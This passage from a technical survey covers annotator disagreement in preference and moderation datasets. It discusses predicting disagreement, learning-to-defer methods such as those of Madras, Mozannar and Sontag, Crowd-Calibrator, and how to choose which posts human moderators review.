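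Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that preference datasets should preserve disagreement because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model's performance. "Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself. They recommend recruiting annotators as a survey would, with quotas for groups in the target population, and collecting ratings as well as pairwise choices, which would record some of the strength of preference that votes leave out. They also recommend publishing each annotator's preferences. HelpSteer2 at first released only average scores but later added the individual ones.

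The argument for keeping disagreement is stronger for datasets than for chatbots. Publishing every vote lets others decide later how to use the votes, but doesn't settle how much influence each view should have. If 30% of annotators prefer a response that helps someone commit a crime, few developers would want a chatbot to produce it 30% of the time. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require a single decision, and suggest that a system could record dissenting views with the decision, as courts do. They also propose measuring "minority regret", how much worse off a minority is with the shared model than with the best model for its own preferences. Unlike checking a reward model's calibration, measuring this regret would directly test how well the finished chatbot serves people who were outvoted.

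## Can predicted disagreement show when to ask a human?

Companies that moderate content or screen medical images often let a model decide the easy cases and pass the rest to people. Predicted disagreement may help choose which cases to pass on, because annotators disagree most about hard ones. However, an extra person can resolve only some kinds of uncertainty.

### Divided people and uncertain models

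Suppose a model has to decide whether three posts are hateful. The first is a joke, and similar jokes in the training data split annotators about evenly. The second is a familiar kind of insult that about 65% of people call hateful. The third uses slang that doesn't appear in the training data. Almost all readers would give it the same label, but the model has no evidence about which one.

| Post | Likely share choosing "hateful" | Chance that two people disagree | Majority label of a large panel | Model's estimate of the share |
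|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | About 50% | 50% | Uncertain | Reliable |
| Insult | About 65% | 46% | Almost certain | Reliable |
| Slang | 2% or 98%, equally likely | 4% | Uncertain | Unreliable |

A well-calibrated classifier gives both the joke and the slang post a probability of 0.5, so its output doesn't distinguish them. However, one more opinion would almost settle the slang post but add very little about the joke.

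### Two ways to predict disagreement

The simplest way to predict disagreement is to calculate it from a classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives label k a probability of q_k, the predicted chance that two people disagree is 1 − Σ q_k². For the slang post this gives 50%, but the real chance is 4%. The alternative is to train a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly. If other posts with rare slang mostly received unanimous votes, the model can learn to predict little disagreement for this one without predicting which label people will choose.

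*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) proves that calculating disagreement from a classifier's predicted label shares gives too high a figure, on average, when annotators have relevant information that the model lacks. Doctors, for example, may have a patient's history when the model has only a photograph. The error is the variance of each label's share among cases that look identical to the model, summed over the labels. For the slang post, the variance is 0.23 for each of the two labels, and the total of 0.46 is the gap between the calculated disagreement of 50% and the actual 4%. Direct prediction avoids this error because it averages the disagreement instead of the shares.

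The researchers compared the two methods on retinal photographs. Doctors had graded each one from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease, and most had between one and three grades. The classifier was trained to predict the share of doctors who gave each grade. The direct models were trained to predict a yes-or-no label, such as whether 1 − Σ p_k² exceeded 0.3. With two or three grades, any disagreement exceeds that threshold. For a smaller test set, three doctors had reached consensus grades through discussion. The table gives the ROC AUC of the best model of each kind.

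| What the model had to detect | Calculated from a classifier | Predicted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors gave different grades | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Doctors' grades were widely spread | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| The majority grade differed from the consensus | 0.790 | 0.810 |

Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by how far the individual grades fell from the consensus. The direct models matched this ranking about as well as the grades of five doctors would, and the classifiers about as well as the grades of four.

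Much of this advantage may come from training the model on the same question used to test it, and hidden information may not be the main reason. Direct prediction also did better on artificially blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, where nothing was hidden from the model (0.853 against 0.791). And when the researchers trained a direct model on the amount of disagreement about the retinal photographs instead of a yes-or-no answer, its ROC AUC fell to 0.763, slightly below the classifier's 0.766.

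Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, compared two methods of predicting how much people's ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language would vary. The methods did about equally well, and their predictions correlated moderately with the actual variance. Items on which annotators held opposing views were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed those views were. A system that relied on these predictions could miss some of the posts that divide people most.

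### When does passing a case on reduce errors?

A person won't necessarily do better on a case that is hard for a model. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that choosing which cases to automate requires estimating both the algorithm's and the human's error on each case.

Older methods let a model pass on a case at a fixed cost, which amounts to passing on every case below some level of confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the human's own loss and called the result learning to defer. The system minimizes

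L = Σ_i [(1 − s_i) ℓ_i(model) + s_i ℓ_i(human)]

where s_i is 1 if the model passes case i to the human and 0 if it decides the case itself. They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should decide these cases despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the human is biased against a group, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

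Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that errors are lowest if the model defers whenever

max_k P(label k is correct) ≤ P(the human is correct)

with both probabilities calculated for the case at hand. If deferring has a cost, the human's advantage has to exceed it.

To learn this rule, they add "defer" to the classifier's list of labels. If y is the correct label, m is the human's answer and q is the model's output, the loss is

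−ln q_y − 1[m = y] ln q_defer

where the bracket counts as 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the probability that each label is correct and the probability that the human is correct. Suppose the two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the human is right 90% of the time on such cases. Dividing 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by their sum gives 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the model defers. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets a small model concentrate on cases that the human gets wrong.

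Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10H, using one randomly drawn vote per image as the human's answer. These votes were right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right 96.3% of the time and passed 48% of the images to the human. When the classifier was instead trained separately and its confidence compared with the human's expected accuracy, the system was right 95.1% of the time and passed on 21% of the images. Joint training therefore used about 23 extra votes for each additional error it prevented. The reported averages also imply that the human was right on about 93% of the images that the jointly trained system passed on, so these were somewhat harder for people too.

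Deferral can also make a system less fair, even if the human is fair. In a simulation with tweets, Mozannar and Sontag's classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The simulated human was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system deferred by comparing confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. Developers therefore need to test the model and the reviewers together.

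### What can one more opinion add?

Learning to defer assumes that each case has a correct answer. This is nearly true of CIFAR-10H, but not of contested posts, where asking a randomly chosen annotator only adds one more vote.

Suppose a decision counts as right if another randomly chosen person would agree with it. If p_k is the share of people who would choose label k, a model that predicts these shares exactly can choose the most popular label and be right with probability max p_k. One random annotator is right with probability Σ p_k². Because no share is larger than max p_k,

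Σ p_k² ≤ max p_k × Σ p_k = max p_k

and the annotator can never do better than the model. The comparison changes when the model can't tell what the shares are.

| Post | Chance of agreement if the model decides | Chance of agreement if one person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 50% | 50% |
| Insult | 65% | 55% |
| Slang | 50% | 96% |

Asking one person therefore helps when the model's estimate of the label distribution is unreliable, not merely when people disagree. This conclusion applies to a reviewer drawn at random from the same population as the annotators. A moderator who knows the site's policy or a doctor who has the patient's history can improve a decision even when the model predicts ordinary annotators' votes perfectly.

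A panel is more reliable than one person, but it can't remove the disagreement. A majority of five would call the insult hateful about 76% of the time. Another random person would agree with the panel's decision 58% of the time, which is still less often than they would agree with the model's. No decision on the joke can satisfy more than half the population. Panels are most useful when the model can't estimate the split and the decision is important enough to justify several opinions.

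A model that abstains avoids a wrong prediction, but the post must still either stay up or come down until a moderator reviews it. Reporting the predicted split gives the moderator more information, which might be a reason to add a warning instead of removing the post. Bisharat and colleagues recommend showing moderators the predicted distribution, but caution that it could bias them as easily as inform them. They did not test whether it improves moderators' decisions.

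### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) first trained a hate-speech classifier on soft labels and let it abstain when its confidence was low. This worked slightly worse than doing the same with a classifier trained on majority labels. The soft labels came from at most five votes per post, and the model was not generally less confident about posts on which annotators disagreed.

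Crowd-Calibrator instead compares a model trained on majority votes with a separate estimate of how people would vote. If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.99 but the estimate is 0.6, the distance is large and the system abstains. If both are 0.5, the distance is zero even though people are expected to split evenly, so the score usually also includes the entropy of the model's prediction.

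For hate speech, Khurana and colleagues estimated the crowd's votes with small networks that each imitated one annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts in other datasets. For language inference, they trained a single network on ChaosNLI's label distributions. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of Crowd-Calibrator on each dataset, measured against the reference labels and averaged over all levels of abstention.

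| Test data | Abstaining by model confidence | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |
| Inference, ChaosNLI | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Inference, WANLI | 0.726 | 0.735 |

Crowd-Calibrator brought no gain on familiar hate-speech data but did better on all three unfamiliar datasets. Those gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose which annotators to imitate based on results on each test set. On ChaosNLI, a system that had to be 90% accurate could answer 8% of items when it used the model's confidence to decide which to answer, and 36% when it used Crowd-Calibrator.

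Crowd-Calibrator also had an advantage in the ChaosNLI comparison because its crowd estimate came from the same pool of annotators as the test labels, while the model it was compared with had learned only from the older SNLI and MNLI labels. Khurana and colleagues did not report how well the crowd estimate performs alone, using its own top answer and confidence. That control would show whether comparing the two predictions adds anything.

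### Which comments should moderators see?

Bisharat and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty can identify the cyberbullying comments that divide annotators. It barely can, as the weak correlation between the two kinds of entropy suggests. The model's entropy detected contested comments with a ROC AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and calibration did not fix this.

They then simulated sending 30% of the comments to moderators and measured how often the model chose the majority label on the rest. One ranking used the annotators' actual disagreement, which a real system would not have.

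| Comments sent to moderators first | Accuracy on the remaining 70% |
|---|---|
| Lowest model confidence | 77.0% |
| Highest actual disagreement | 75.0% |
| Both combined | 77.2% |

Even perfect information about how the five annotators had split did not beat the model's own confidence. Contested comments accounted for 85% of the model's errors, but they also made up about three quarters of the dataset, so knowing that a comment is contested does little to predict whether the model got it wrong. When half the comments went to moderators, the combined ranking reached 82.8%, compared with 79.7% for confidence alone. Bisharat and colleagues discount part of this gain because removing the most divided comments also removes the least reliable majority labels from the test. The simulation measured only the comments the model kept, so it doesn't show whether moderators would have judged the others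 better.

Bisharat and colleagues conclude that platforms should use model confidence to choose comments for review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation based on the Civil Comments dataset, gives nearly the opposite advice. It warns that a model can be most confident about the posts that people disagree on. Moderators who see only low-confidence posts could then miss satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. The study recommends using signals that developers have checked against annotators' disagreement to choose posts for value-laden review.

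The two recommendations serve different purposes. Confidence works better for catching posts on which the model will miss the majority label, but it works poorly for making sure people decide contested questions, because a model can predict the majority label correctly while a large minority objects. For the same reason, the verdicts of automated chatbot judges alone aren't enough to identify which comparisons need more human votes.

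*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests the second purpose by treating the quarter of hate-speech comments with the most varied annotator ratings as the ones to send for review, then scoring how well different signals detect them. One signal is how similar a language model's reasoning is across five attempts at the same comment. The study calls varied ratings a stand-in for review priority because they don't show whether a comment is ambiguous or people's values differ.
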